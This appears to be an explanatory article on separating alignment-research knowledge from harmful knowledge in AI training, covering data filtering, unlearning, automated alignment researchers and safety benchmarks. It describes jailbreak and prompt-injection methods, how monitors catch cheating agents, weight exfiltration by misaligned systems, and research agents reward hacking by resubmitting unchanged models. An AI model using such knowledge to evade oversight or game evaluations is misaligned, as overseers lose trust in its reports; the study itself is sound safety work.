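# Can AI systems learn alignment research without learning how to cause harm?

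## What would it mean to separate alignment knowledge from harmful knowledge?

Alignment research is the work of making AI systems do what their makers and users intend. It includes training a model to tell the truth even when a lie would please the user, checking how it behaves under pressure, and building monitors to catch misbehavior. AI developers would like AI systems to take over some of this work without being useful to somebody who wants to build a weapon or break into a hospital's computers. A large language model acquires the ability to help with both alignment research and such harm from the same pretraining corpus, the very large body of text it learns from before developers train it to act as an assistant.

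AI systems already do alignment research in a limited form. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner built research agents on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and set them to reduce ten known faults in smaller models, including deception, reward hacking (scoring well on a measure without doing what the user wants) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts written to get past a model's safety training). Four agents compiled a survey of published methods. Five more then worked in parallel. Each read the survey, searched the web, proposed a method and trained the faulty model for about half an hour. For all ten faults, the top-ranked method beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The jailbreak benchmarks disguised harmful requests by adding an adversarial string of characters, using a role-play persona or rewording them. An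 agent that can defend a model against such prompts has presumably learned something about how to attack one.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes both goals. Its priorities for biological and chemical security include shared filters that keep weapons-related content out of training data. Its passage on loss of control starts from the fact that developers now use AI systems to automate major parts of safety and oversight. Developers can easily pursue both goals if the weapons text and the alignment text are in different documents, but this becomes harder the more the two overlap.

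### How knowledge enters a model

During pretraining, a model repeatedly predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the training program adjusts the model's parameters, also called weights, to make the right token more likely next time. Facts that help with prediction end up in the parameters whether or not anyone wanted the model to learn them. Midtraining is a shorter stage that follows, using selected text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained their models on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining, with extra instructional and specialist material in the second stage. Fine-tuning comes next. It trains the existing model further on a smaller dataset, and it includes the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. A model can also get knowledge from its prompt. This in-context knowledge, which a user or a search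 tool supplies while the model is running, is never stored in the parameters.

A developer who cleans only the pretraining corpus has therefore dealt with just one of the four routes. The later routes also matter more than they used to, because improvements in AI systems increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

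Most safeguards are added during fine-tuning. In refusal training, developers give the model examples of harmful requests paired with refusals until it declines such requests in general. This changes what the model outputs but does little to what it knows, so *Position* (Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes suppressing a capability from removing it and classes refusal training as suppression. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safety fine-tuning and related methods have struggled to withstand more than a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, where one step is one update to the parameters. A few dozen updates are too few to teach a model virology from nothing, so the knowledge must have been there already. Anyone can run this attack on an open-weight model, because its parameters are free to download and retrain, while an attacker targeting a closed model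 looks for a jailbreak.

Developers can try to remove harmful knowledge in two ways. Unlearning changes a trained model so it no longer shows certain knowledge. Data filtering removes selected text from the corpus before training, so the model never learns from it.

### Four kinds of knowledge

The corpus holds four kinds of capability-relevant knowledge that bear on this problem, and a developer could reasonably treat each one differently.

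Harmful knowledge covers techniques for attacking people, computers or infrastructure. One harmless example is that a heap overflow, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory, can let an outsider alter what the program does. Much of this knowledge is dual-use, meaning it serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Siddiqui and colleagues give the example of virology, which vaccine developers need and which could also help somebody make a pathogen. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a widely used set of test questions on biological, chemical and computer security, mainly tests offensive knowledge. It largely leaves out defensive knowledge such as biosafety protocols, because removing that from a model would make it worse at beneficial work.

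Model-attack knowledge is knowledge of how people make AI models misbehave, for instance by jailbreaking them or planting poisoned examples in their training data. A mild and well-known example is that a model playing a character will sometimes answer a question it would otherwise refuse.

Oversight knowledge concerns how developers train, test and monitor AI systems. For example, evaluators often keep a benchmark hidden so that nobody can tune a model to it. Oversight knowledge also includes a model's information about its own circumstances. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) treats this "situational awareness" as a possible target for unlearning, separate from weapons and hacking.

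General AI research knowledge is the machine learning a researcher needs both to align AI systems and to make them more capable. For example, knowing that the learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters is as useful for making a model more honest as for making it more powerful.

The answer may differ for each of these kinds of knowledge. A researcher can study why models flatter their users without knowing about viral vectors, so withholding most harm knowledge seems, at least at first, unlikely to hinder alignment research much. Model-attack knowledge overlaps almost entirely with alignment knowledge, because people who defend models test them by attacking them. Oversight knowledge poses a different problem, because anyone who can design a good monitor has a fair idea of how to evade it. A model without general AI research knowledge could hardly do alignment research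 at all. The kinds also overlap with each other. A paper on reward hacking, for example, usually describes both how a model gamed a test and how the test worked. Most experiments on withholding knowledge deal with harm knowledge or stand-ins for it, such as medicine, so applying their results to the other kinds is an inference.

### Two reasons to withhold it

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, distinguishes misuse from misalignment by who the adversary is. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's intent. In misalignment, it is the AI system, which knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The two can combine, for example when a misaligned system recruits a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights.

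A developer worried about misuse looks for text that would help someone without expertise cause harm. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic filtered out material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For misalignment, they proposed in their conclusion filtering out AI research papers that describe how an AI system could scheme, deceive or sabotage, and documents that encourage it to. They hope that a model trained without such texts would be both less capable of those behaviours and less inclined to them. The second effect has no real counterpart in the misuse case. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports some evidence that text about AI in the training corpus affects how aligned a model turns out.

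*The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights* (Roger, 2024) lists information that could be removed to limit the harm a misaligned model can do. The list includes virology, because a system that knows no biology would struggle to threaten anyone with a bioweapon, as well as known software vulnerabilities and known jailbreaks. It also includes information that would be of little interest to a terrorist, such as who runs the AI company, the geopolitical situation, and why a misaligned system might gain from pretending to be aligned.

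Roger then made exceptions, allowing AI systems that do conceptual alignment research to know about deceptive alignment and those that work on jailbreak defences to know about jailbreaks. These exceptions are sensible but risky, because an AI system doing alignment research inside a company works close to the safeguards meant to contain it. If it is misaligned, its knowledge of them is especially worrying. Misuse is the smaller concern in that setting because the company can restrict the system to vetted staff, though insiders can misuse it too. The concerns are roughly reversed for a model that the company releases to the public. So which texts to withhold depends on where the model will run as well as what it will do.

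Solving alignment would not eliminate misuse, because a system that reliably does what people want is also more useful to people who want to do serious harm. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, even though alignment need not do so in principle.

### Three tests of success

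A developer who claims to have separated the two kinds of ability should have to show that the system lacks the harmful one, that it can still do alignment research, and that the harmful ability does not return. Barez and colleagues list similar requirements for unlearning: the effect should carry over to other phrasings of the same knowledge, the system should keep its benign abilities, and the lost knowledge should be hard to relearn.

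**The harmful ability is absent.** Evaluators usually start with multiple-choice questions like those in WMDP. A model that scores low may lack the knowledge or may only fail to show it. Roger and his co-author Aghyad Deeb devised a test to tell the difference. Suppose a model is meant to have unlearned 200 unrelated facts. The evaluator fine-tunes it on 100 of them, which gets it to try to answer, and then asks about the other 100. Learning the first 100 facts can't help the model infer the rest, so if it now does well on them, they were still in its parameters. On facts that models had learned in pretraining, none of the unlearning methods they tried removed a large share of the information, and Roger concluded that such methods were much closer to refusal training than to removal.

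Even a clean result here would show only which facts are in the model's parameters, not whether a person could do harm with the model's help. WMDP measures the latter only by proxy.

**Successful separation would leave the ability to do alignment research intact.** Filtering studies check for side effects, but with general tests. Chen, Tucker and colleagues tested their models on prose, code, mathematics, natural science and general knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues used single questions and answers, and skipped the training that would have made their models fluent assistants or agents. Neither study gave its models an alignment research task, so a finding of no loss in general ability is only limited evidence that they could still do such research.

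The automated-researcher experiment of Chen, Wen and Kirchner suggests what a direct measurement could look like. For each benchmark they computed the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

closed fraction = (score after training − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A method that raises a model's score from 0.4 to 0.7, where 1 is perfect, closes half the gap. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these fractions over several benchmarks, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. One could run the same contest with agents built on a filtered model and agents built on an unfiltered one, and compare the results. The comparison would still cover only faults that already have a good benchmark. Chen, Wen and Kirchner deliberately set aside harder problems such as scalable oversight, which means supervising systems on tasks that people struggle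 to judge, and a gap in a model's knowledge might hurt most on those problems.

**The harmful knowledge should stay absent.** One threat is that an attacker restores it by retraining the model, so the natural measure is how much retraining that takes. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) withheld medical text as a test case and counted how many tokens of it a model then needed to predict unseen medical text as well as an unfiltered model did. Such a count can't guarantee that the knowledge stays absent, because a determined attacker may be willing to do that much retraining.

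New information is the other threat. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still use dangerous knowledge when it appeared in the prompt. Barez and colleagues add that a model may rebuild a missing capability by combining harmless facts it kept. Retraining is mainly a worry for open-weight models. New information is probably the harder problem for an alignment research agent, because its job includes reading papers and searching the web.

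The tests conflict. Deleting most of the training corpus would remove most of the harmful knowledge but ruin the research, while deleting nothing would preserve both. *The case for removing AI alignment and ML from the training dataset* (2023), which proposes withholding the alignment literature itself, acknowledges this tradeoff: "An AI that knows literally nothing is very safe, but also useless."

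### An early case for exclusion

The idea of leaving dangerous text out of training predates these filtering experiments. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a short online post by a writer with a background in cybersecurity, argues for excluding information about computer intrusion and, less confidently, about biology. The author would exclude records of specific software flaws, as well as information about techniques for exploiting them, operating system protections against exploitation, and hacking tools.

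The author thought a small classifier could easily find such text and would not have to catch all of it, because models of the time needed many examples to learn anything. The author also argued that the information was narrow and self-contained, that few legitimate users needed it, and that specialists who did could train narrow models of their own. An attacker would have to train a model, or obtain one and fine-tune it, which would take money and skill. A misaligned model would have to find the missing techniques online or invent them. The author expected both to come later than other sources of misalignment risk, and hoped the delay would allow more time for safety work, including AI-assisted work.

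Part of that forecast now looks wrong, because research agents routinely search the web. Whether an agent could learn to break into a well-defended computer that way is a separate question.

A commenter objected that a model with no security knowledge would write insecure code, and that hurried users would deploy it anyway. The author replied that the corpus could keep information about common mistakes and how to avoid them, which safe programming requires, but leave out exploitation techniques and lists of recent flaws, which ordinary developers don't need. This is a reasonable answer for much of cybersecurity, but it depends on defenders and attackers needing different knowledge, and in jailbreak research their needs mostly overlap.

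The post does not discuss that case, and its author said the proposal was not directly relevant to the alignment problem. It mentions information on AI safety once, alongside nuclear energy and solar panels, among other things a developer might want to exclude. The author left all of them out of scope.

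## What does an AI system need to know to do alignment research?

Alignment research includes very different jobs. One researcher looks for the part of a neural network that responds to dishonesty, while another writes exam questions to test a model's knowledge of pathogens. An AI system needs some knowledge of machine learning to help with either job, but it needs virology only to help write the exam questions.

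The table estimates how deeply an AI system would need each of the four kinds of knowledge in order to contribute to six kinds of alignment work. The estimates are based on an analysis of what the work involves, not on measurements.

**Analysis: knowledge needed for six kinds of alignment work**

| Kind of work | Harm knowledge | Model-attack knowledge | Oversight knowledge | General AI research knowledge |
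|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | None, unless the concept under study is harmful | Some | Some | Deep |
| Supervising models on tasks people cannot easily check | Depends on the subject of the task | Some | Deep | Deep |
| Reducing reward hacking | None in most settings | Some | Deep | Deep |
| Training flawed models for study | None, unless the flaw is harmful expertise | Deep | Some | Deep |
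| Testing robustness to misuse | Enough to recognise a harmful request, more to grade answers | Deep | Some | Deep |
| Evaluating dangerous capabilities | Expert, for whoever writes and grades the test | Some | Deep | Some |

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. A common tool is the probe, a small classifier that takes a model's activations (the numbers its layers compute while it processes a text) and predicts some property of the text, such as whether it is an insult. Whatever the property, building a probe requires statistics and a good understanding of how language models work. Learning these skills also brings some knowledge of attacks, because a researcher who finds the direction in a model's activations that governs refusal can edit it to weaken refusals as well as strengthen them.

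Much of the research on supervising stronger models also requires no knowledge of how to cause harm. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues built agents to study how to train a strong model with supervision from only a weaker one, which is a machine-learning problem. But the tasks being supervised can include questions about biology. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) names two datasets that are common in this field: GPQA, which consists of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, and QuALITY, which tests understanding of long texts. An overseer who has to check an answer about viruses needs either knowledge of virology or a method that works without it. Researchers can develop that method on physics questions, but eventually someone will want to apply it to a model that does biology.

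The knowledge an AI system needs for research may also let it tell which of its work people can check. The post *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do* proposes training agents on questions that people can grade and relying on them to stay truthful on questions that people can't. To test the agents, developers might withhold all text from after 2020 and see whether the agents rediscover later results. A commenter objected that an agent might behave well only when it knows people can evaluate its work. Keeping the agent from telling the difference would require severely restricting its knowledge, which the commenter called "plausibly crippling for many kinds of research assistance."

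Researchers sometimes train flawed models on purpose to study a fault and test remedies under controlled conditions. They need to know which training data produces which misbehaviour, and an attacker who wants to poison a model's training data needs much the same knowledge. But the flaw itself can be harmless. For many experiments, researchers can use a model that flatters its users, and they don't need to teach it dangerous chemistry.

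People who test robustness to misuse depend even more on knowing how to attack models. Ren and colleagues used HarmBench, a set of 410 behaviours that violate laws or norms, to test 1,405 jailbreak templates written by people, a program in which one model writes and refines jailbreaks against another, and a method that searches for a string of text that breaks down refusals. A researcher who runs such tests has to know the attacks well but needs only a general idea of why each behaviour is harmful, though judging the model's answers may require more knowledge.

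### What the automated researchers drew on

The record of 1,601 training methods proposed in the automated-researcher experiment makes it possible to check part of the table. The paper on the experiment, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), covers ten faults: sycophancy, compliance with jailbreaks, prompt injection (obeying an instruction hidden in a document or tool output), power seeking, deception, hallucination, social bias, privacy violations, reward hacking and concealing uncertainty. For each fault, the experimenters picked an open-weight model of 2 to 7 billion parameters that already showed it, so the agents did not have to create any flawed models.

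A second copy of Claude Opus 4.8 read each method's code before it ran and rejected any method that used benchmark data or took training examples from the agent or any larger model. The experimenters also disqualified a trained model if it scored clearly below the original model on general knowledge, school mathematics or following instructions. The agents worked on each fault for up to 48 hours.

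According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect score, depending on the fault. On deception, the main run closed 82% of the gap, and several runs averaged 85%. The most successful methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. The experimenters paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the faults, with up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

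This comparison favours the agents. They could try about 150 methods per fault and keep the best, while the human researchers never saw how their ideas performed. On deception, the six human proposals closed 20% of the gap on average. The best of them did far better, and Anthropic puts the agents' best method only 20% ahead of it. The claim that the fixes did not reduce general ability is also weaker than it sounds. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten faults, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, and the check would have missed most drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points.

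All ten tasks drew heavily on general AI research knowledge. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers, was the main technique in 56% of the methods. Another 28% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Most methods also included a way to keep the model close to its original weights so that it would not lose other abilities.

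A follow-up on sycophancy suggests that this technical knowledge mattered more than the training examples. When the agents could use only supervised fine-tuning, their best method closed 6.0% of the gap with public data and 4.5% with any permitted data. Allowing one more technique, in which the model also learns to match the output probabilities of a frozen copy of itself, raised the figure to 18.7%, and allowing any technique raised it to 26.4%. Chen and colleagues treat this as a case study because it covers one fault in one model.

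The agents needed knowledge of model attacks to work on jailbreaks and prompt injection, and they used it elsewhere too. In 41% of all methods, they wrapped training examples in hostile material such as injected instructions, jailbreak suffixes or false premises. They also used knowledge of oversight throughout, since they knew the benchmarks' names and had to reason about what each one rewarded.

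Knowledge of how to cause harm seems to have played a small part. The jailbreak task involved harmful requests, but the rules stopped the agents from writing the model's answers themselves. They had to use public datasets, simple templates and text produced by the small model. Opus 4.8's knowledge of weapons could therefore hardly enter the training data. That knowledge may still have helped the agents choose examples, and the experimenters did not test agents without it.

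Better harm knowledge might help an agent to separate harmful requests from harmless ones more finely. In a longer run on a 32-billion-parameter model, the agents tried to improve ten safety measures at once. Their smallest gain was on "harmful uplift", meaning useful help with harmful requests, where the best accepted method closed only 9.4% of the gap. A rejected method closed 43.2%, but the model it produced also refused too many harmless requests. The agents had all of Opus 4.8's knowledge, however, and still did not find a way to separate the two kinds of request more finely.

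The experimenters also varied the information available to the agents while they worked. On sycophancy, agents with the full setup closed 23.3% of the gap, those without internet access or a survey of the literature closed 20.7%, and those with the survey but no internet closed 29.4%. Each figure comes from a single run, and repeated runs of the same setup differed by more than these figures do, so their order means little. Still, the agents did reasonably well with no papers to read, presumably because Opus 4.8 had already learned much of the relevant machine learning in training.

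The experiment excluded work that is hard to check, where a gap in an agent's knowledge might do the most damage. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that much alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise, and that an automated research programme could produce convincing work with serious errors that neither people nor agents notice. If a fix for sycophancy fails, benchmarks show it within an hour. But an agent that knows no biology might write a plausible but wrong assessment of a biological risk, and its readers might accept it.

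### A reward-hacking detector and a biological misuse test

To build a detector for reward hacking by research agents, an AI system has to list the ways an agent could cheat, collect records of agents at work, label examples, train or prompt a judge model, and measure how often the judge misses cheating or flags honest work. Chen and colleagues built a similar detector to monitor their own automated researchers. The detector splits the record of an agent's work, including its written reasoning, into chunks. A judge model rates each chunk from 1 (legitimate research) to 5 (a cheat the agent carried out), and the highest rating becomes the rating for the whole record. Opus 4.8 then reads every flagged record in full.

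The judge's list of cheating categories includes reading hidden test data, editing the scoring program, and reporting only the best of many random starts. The monitor caught cheating in 39 of the 1,601 records. In 26 of those 39, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score, which one agent described as "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model." Recognizing this as cheating requires knowing that scores vary by chance between evaluations, but it doesn't require any knowledge of weapons.

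A detector for agents in a biology laboratory would need some knowledge of biology to notice faked or meaningless results. For agents that write code or train models, general AI research knowledge and oversight knowledge should be enough. Oversight knowledge is also the project's main hazard, because the designer has to think through how an agent might hide in order to catch one that tries hard to escape detection. Chen and colleagues note that their agents were not trying hard to do so.

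A test of biological misuse, by contrast, requires expert harm knowledge at every stage. Suppose the company wants to know whether a model could help someone with little training cause harm with a pathogen. Somebody has to decide which steps would stop such a person, write questions about them, settle the correct answers and judge the model's responses. A question about an easy step would raise a false alarm, and a wrong answer key could make a dangerous model look safe.

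The machine-learning part of the project is fairly routine by comparison. A program has to ask the model the questions many times, try different prompts to get its best performance, and calculate how certain the result is. For a multiple-choice test such as WMDP, the program can also do the scoring, since it only has to compare the model's letters with the answer key set by experts.

Grading free text is harder to delegate. The judge that Chen and colleagues used for jailbreaks scores a clear refusal as 1, meaningful partial help as 5 to 7, and concrete help that someone could act on as 8 to 10. A grader with a general education can recognize a refusal, but telling instructions that would work from fluent nonsense takes much of the expertise that the test is supposed to measure.

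The company could therefore divide the work. Vetted human experts would write the questions and grade the free-text answers, while an AI system without harm knowledge ran the test and analysed the scores. This would be slower and more expensive than full automation, experts are scarce, and the AI system could not notice a bad question. But it means that a developer does not have to put harm knowledge into a general research agent, even for the task in the table that most requires it.

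### Does a model have to see bad material to recognise it?

A common objection to filtering is that a model can't recognise what it has never seen. The evidence comes mostly from toxic language, such as insults and slurs. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (2023), an early study of how the choice of pretraining text affects a model, found that developers had to choose between a model that was better at identifying toxic text and one that produced less of it. Fine-tuning reduced the effects of the pretraining text but did not remove them.

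Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this under tighter control. They trained copies of Olmo-1B, a small open language model, on cleaned web text and posts from 4chan, an online forum known for unrestrained and often hateful discussion. They varied the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25% in steps of five percentage points and kept the amount of clean text fixed, so any harm from the toxic text could not come from having less clean text. They trained each version twice.

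The models became steadily better at detecting toxic text as the share of 4chan text in their training data rose. A moderate amount also slightly improved their general knowledge. However, when the models wrote freely, their output became more toxic with every addition. Li and colleagues then applied activation steering, which shifts some of a model's internal activations away from a direction associated with toxic text while it writes. With steering, models trained on some 4chan text produced less toxic output than the model trained only on clean text. This benefit reversed at high shares, and Li and colleagues do not recommend a 25% share.

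Their explanation is that a model stores a concept more distinctly when it has seen more examples of it. They define the entanglement of a feature *i* as its greatest overlap with any other feature:

entanglement(*i*) = max over *j* ≠ *i* of |*vᵢ* · *vⱼ*|

Here *vᵢ* is the direction, a vector of length 1, that represents feature *i* in the model. The value is 0 when this direction is at right angles to all the others, so changing the feature doesn't disturb them, and 1 when it coincides with another. In a toy model that stored 12 features in four dimensions, the entanglement of a rare feature fell sharply as Li and colleagues added examples of it. If toxicity behaves the same way in a real model, too few examples would leave it entangled with unrelated concepts, and steering against it would do more damage.

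The objection depends on a stronger claim than this supports. The model trained only on clean text could still recognise much toxic language. When Li and colleagues trained probes on the two extreme models, average accuracy was only about one percentage point higher for the model trained with 4chan data than for the one trained without it, although the difference was larger for the most accurate probes. The clean text also contained a little toxic language, which may have been enough to teach the model a rough concept of toxicity.

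*Safety Pretraining* (2025) takes a middle course by rewriting harmful text. In one format, a language model turns the original into a conversation between a parent and a middle-school-age child. The parent rephrases anything harmful and explains why it is sensitive, and every sentence must be safe out of context. A model trained on the rewritten text still sees the idea, but with a reason not to copy it.

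That approach suits hateful text because most of the danger lies in the wording and the attitude. It suits weapons less well, because the rewrite instructions require the parent and child to discuss every idea in the original, and in a technical protocol the ideas are the dangerous part. To use this method for chemistry, a developer would have to drop the working details and keep the explanation of why the subject is dangerous.

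How much a model must know about causing harm in order to recognise it therefore depends on the kind of harm. Anyone who knows what makes a sentence insulting can write an insult, but a model can learn from a newspaper that a request for help with a nerve agent is dangerous without learning how to make one. So the experiments on toxic text probably overstate how much recognition a developer would lose by filtering out technical weapons documents, provided that ordinary descriptions of the danger stay in the corpus. This is an inference, and it probably doesn't apply to graders that must judge whether an answer would work. Refusal training also relies on the model recognising dangerous requests, even when its training data has been filtered.

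A reader can often copy and use an example of a successful jailbreak, so a training set that teaches a model to recognise attacks also teaches it what attacks look like. Rewriting the examples would help only if the new versions explained the trick without including a working prompt, and even then an explanation that helps a defender might also help an attacker.

### Why general AI research knowledge is the hardest to separate

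Alignment research overlaps most with general AI research because many alignment methods are training methods with a particular goal. If Chen and colleagues had scored mathematics instead of deception, the same agents would have been doing capability research, using the same preference optimisation, safeguards against forgetting and precautions against overfitting (doing well on a test without improving more broadly). A developer who limits a deployed model's help with AI research will therefore also limit its help with alignment.

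People disagree about how much of alignment is this kind of work. In a comment on *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, one person guessed that AI systems able to do week-long machine-learning tasks, but with no interesting ideas of their own, could speed up safety research five- to tenfold if they were cheap and fast enough. Another replied that real progress depends on a person deeply understanding intelligence and agency, and that such tasks are probably less than 90% of the path to that understanding. People who take the second view would want an AI system to know more about the theory of agents and perhaps less about training runs, but on either view it would have little reason to know about pathogens.

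One might hope to separate the two fields by their results instead, by finding out whether progress on safety is distinct from progress in capability. Ren and colleagues tried to measure this in 2024. They took the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks, including school mathematics and medical exam questions, and arranged them in a table *B* with one row per model. After putting the columns on a common scale, they used principal component analysis to find PC₁, the weighting of the benchmarks along which the models differed most. Each model then received a single score:

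capabilities score of model *i* = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. Ren and colleagues calculated the Spearman correlation between this score and each safety benchmark. Spearman correlation compares only the order of the models, so 100% would mean that the models came in the same order on both. The researchers counted anything below 40% as low.

Around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability. The correlations were 77.7% for GPQA and 88.8% for QuALITY, both used in research on supervising stronger models, and 81.2% for TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions. A company could report safety progress on these benchmarks just by building a more capable model, which Ren and colleagues call safetywashing. Resistance to jailbreaks had negative correlations, between −28.4% and −42.8%, so more capable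 models were, if anything, easier to jailbreak. Sycophancy also got worse with capability. Ren and colleagues left out interpretability because it had no well-established benchmarks.

Later results are less consistent. *PropensityBench* (2025), which tests whether models choose dangerous actions when they have the opportunity, found a correlation of only about 0.10 between a model's safety and its general quality as rated by users. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) measured the correlation between capability and misalignment in a growing set of models. It was −0.45 for the original 21 models and −0.16 for a pool of 40, though the second estimate was too uncertain to rule out the first. Among models from the same organisation, the correlation was positive for some organisations and negative for others, and averaged near zero. Differences between developers may therefore explain part of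 the correlation across all models.

"Safety" may also be too broad a term for a single answer. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 56 benchmarks and found that those labelled with the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order. Benchmarks for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often ranked models differently from others with the same label. The paper does not treat this as a sign of poor construction, because such concepts may have several dimensions. A correlation found for one jailbreak or bias test may therefore not hold for another.

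Even a perfect correlation study would only measure whether models become safer as they become more capable, not what a researcher needs to know to make them safer. Low correlations are good news for anyone who wants to direct research towards safety, but safety researchers would still need general AI research knowledge. For example, even when jailbreak resistance is quite independent of capability, the person or agent who improves it still has to understand training, evaluation and statistics.

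Among the models Ren and colleagues tested, the more capable ones almost always knew more that could help an attacker. They scored WMDP so that knowing less about weapons counted as safer, and these scores had correlations with capability of −87.5% for biology, −81.1% for chemistry and −86.0% for computer security. An alignment research agent has to be highly capable, so under ordinary training it would probably acquire this knowledge even though most of its work does not require it.

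## What happens when harmful documents are removed before training?

A developer can filter a capable model's training data to keep the model from learning about weapons. Two groups published experiments on this in August 2025. Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic filtered out text on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues filtered out text related to biological threats, then tried hard to restore the missing knowledge.

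### From a definition to a trained model

A developer begins by defining what to remove, because "dangerous biology" is too vague for a program to act on. Chen, Tucker and colleagues used a written description of the CBRN content that counts as harmful, which they call a constitution. O'Brien and colleagues relied on two collections of papers from the makers of the WMDP benchmark, rather than trying to settle for themselves where the boundary should lie. One collection held 24,453 scientific papers with knowledge relevant to biological threats, including papers used to write the benchmark's questions, and the other held 66,360 papers on general biology. O'Brien and colleagues set out to remove text like the first collection and keep text like the second.

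The next step is to gather labelled examples for training a classifier to tell the two kinds of text apart. The WMDP papers can supply examples, but nearly all of them are scientific articles, and the same facts can appear online in a lecture or an exam. O'Brien and colleagues therefore had one language model rewrite papers as lecture transcripts, exams and articles, and had a larger one label about 75,000 web documents.

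The trained classifier scores every document, and the developer removes those that score above a chosen threshold. Precision is the share of removed documents that are harmful, and recall is the share of harmful documents that are removed. Lowering the threshold usually raises recall and reduces precision. With a threshold of 0.5, the two-stage filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed 2.02% of the midtraining documents. O'Brien and colleagues preferred to remove too much rather than too little, so they set the threshold at 0.0105, which removed about 5%. A filter can also act on individual tokens and leave the rest of a document in place, as in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026).

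Removing documents shrinks the corpus, and a model trained on less text may perform worse for that reason alone. Chen, Tucker and colleagues avoided this by filtering a larger pool, so that the filtered and unfiltered datasets had the same number of examples. O'Brien and colleagues instead trained their filtered models on a little of the remaining text twice.

Finally, the researchers train one model from scratch on the filtered text and another, with the same size and settings, on the unfiltered text. Comparing the two allows them to attribute a difference in knowledge to the filter. Training the second model also doubles the cost, which helps explain why published experiments use small models. A $476,000 computing contract covered the pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance*, whose models have 6.9 billion parameters, far fewer than a leading commercial system.

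### A third less knowledge, or three points

Chen, Tucker and colleagues compared several kinds of classifier. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely names from a list of hazardous CBRN entities occurred in a document. FastText, a simple and fast program, learned which words and word pairs tend to appear in harmful text. Another classifier used a "canary" model specialised in harmful CBRN material, and a document was probably harmful if the canary predicted it much better than an ordinary model did. For the other classifiers, the researchers used the constitution and either prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to flag violations or fine-tuned a much smaller model on labelled examples.

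They had no labelled documents to test these classifiers on, so they generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered harmless chemistry and biology questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on 57 subjects, and a version without safety training answered harmful questions from WMDP. The researchers scored the classifiers by F1, which is high only if precision and recall are both high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

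On a scale where a perfect classifier scores 1, the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 0.96, followed by the small fine-tuned model at 0.94. Running Claude 3.5 Sonnet over an entire corpus would have cost too much, so the researchers used the small model instead.

They then trained pairs of what they call medium-sized models and tested them on WMDP questions. The unfiltered model answered 33.7% correctly and the filtered one 30.8%. Each question has four options, so a model that guesses gets about 25%, and Chen, Tucker and colleagues count only what lies above that:

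share of ability kept = (30.8 − 25) ÷ (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 ÷ 8.7 ≈ 0.67

The filtered model's advantage over guessing was about a third smaller than the unfiltered model's, which is the source of the headline figure of a 33% reduction. It got about three fewer questions right out of every hundred. Both scores have a margin of error of 0.4 points either way, so if one score is too high and the other too low, the reduction could be as small as 25% or as large as 41%.

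The formula is reasonable, since a fall to 25% would mean that nothing measurable was left. But it makes a small change look large when the unfiltered model had learned little. Suppose a model either has learned an answer or picks one of the four options at random. Then the unfiltered model had learned about 12% of the answers and the filtered one about 8%. This difference is weak evidence about what filtering would do to a model that would otherwise learn most of the answers.

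Because the prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score, the researchers also tried a two-step filter that combined it with the small classifier. Surprisingly, models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the CBRN questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Adding the list of hazardous names to the small classifier made no consistent difference.

Chen, Tucker and colleagues suspect that the generated test documents were too unlike real web pages. An answer to an exam question is easy to classify, but a real document may contain only one useful paragraph in an otherwise unrelated discussion. The researchers also suggest that harm is easier to convey through labelled examples than to define in a prompt. If the second step rechecked only the documents that the small classifier had flagged, to limit the cost of running an expensive model, it may have let the most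 informative ones back in. A high F1 score on artificial documents was a poor guide to how well the filter would work, which the researchers discovered only by training models.

### *Deep Ignorance*

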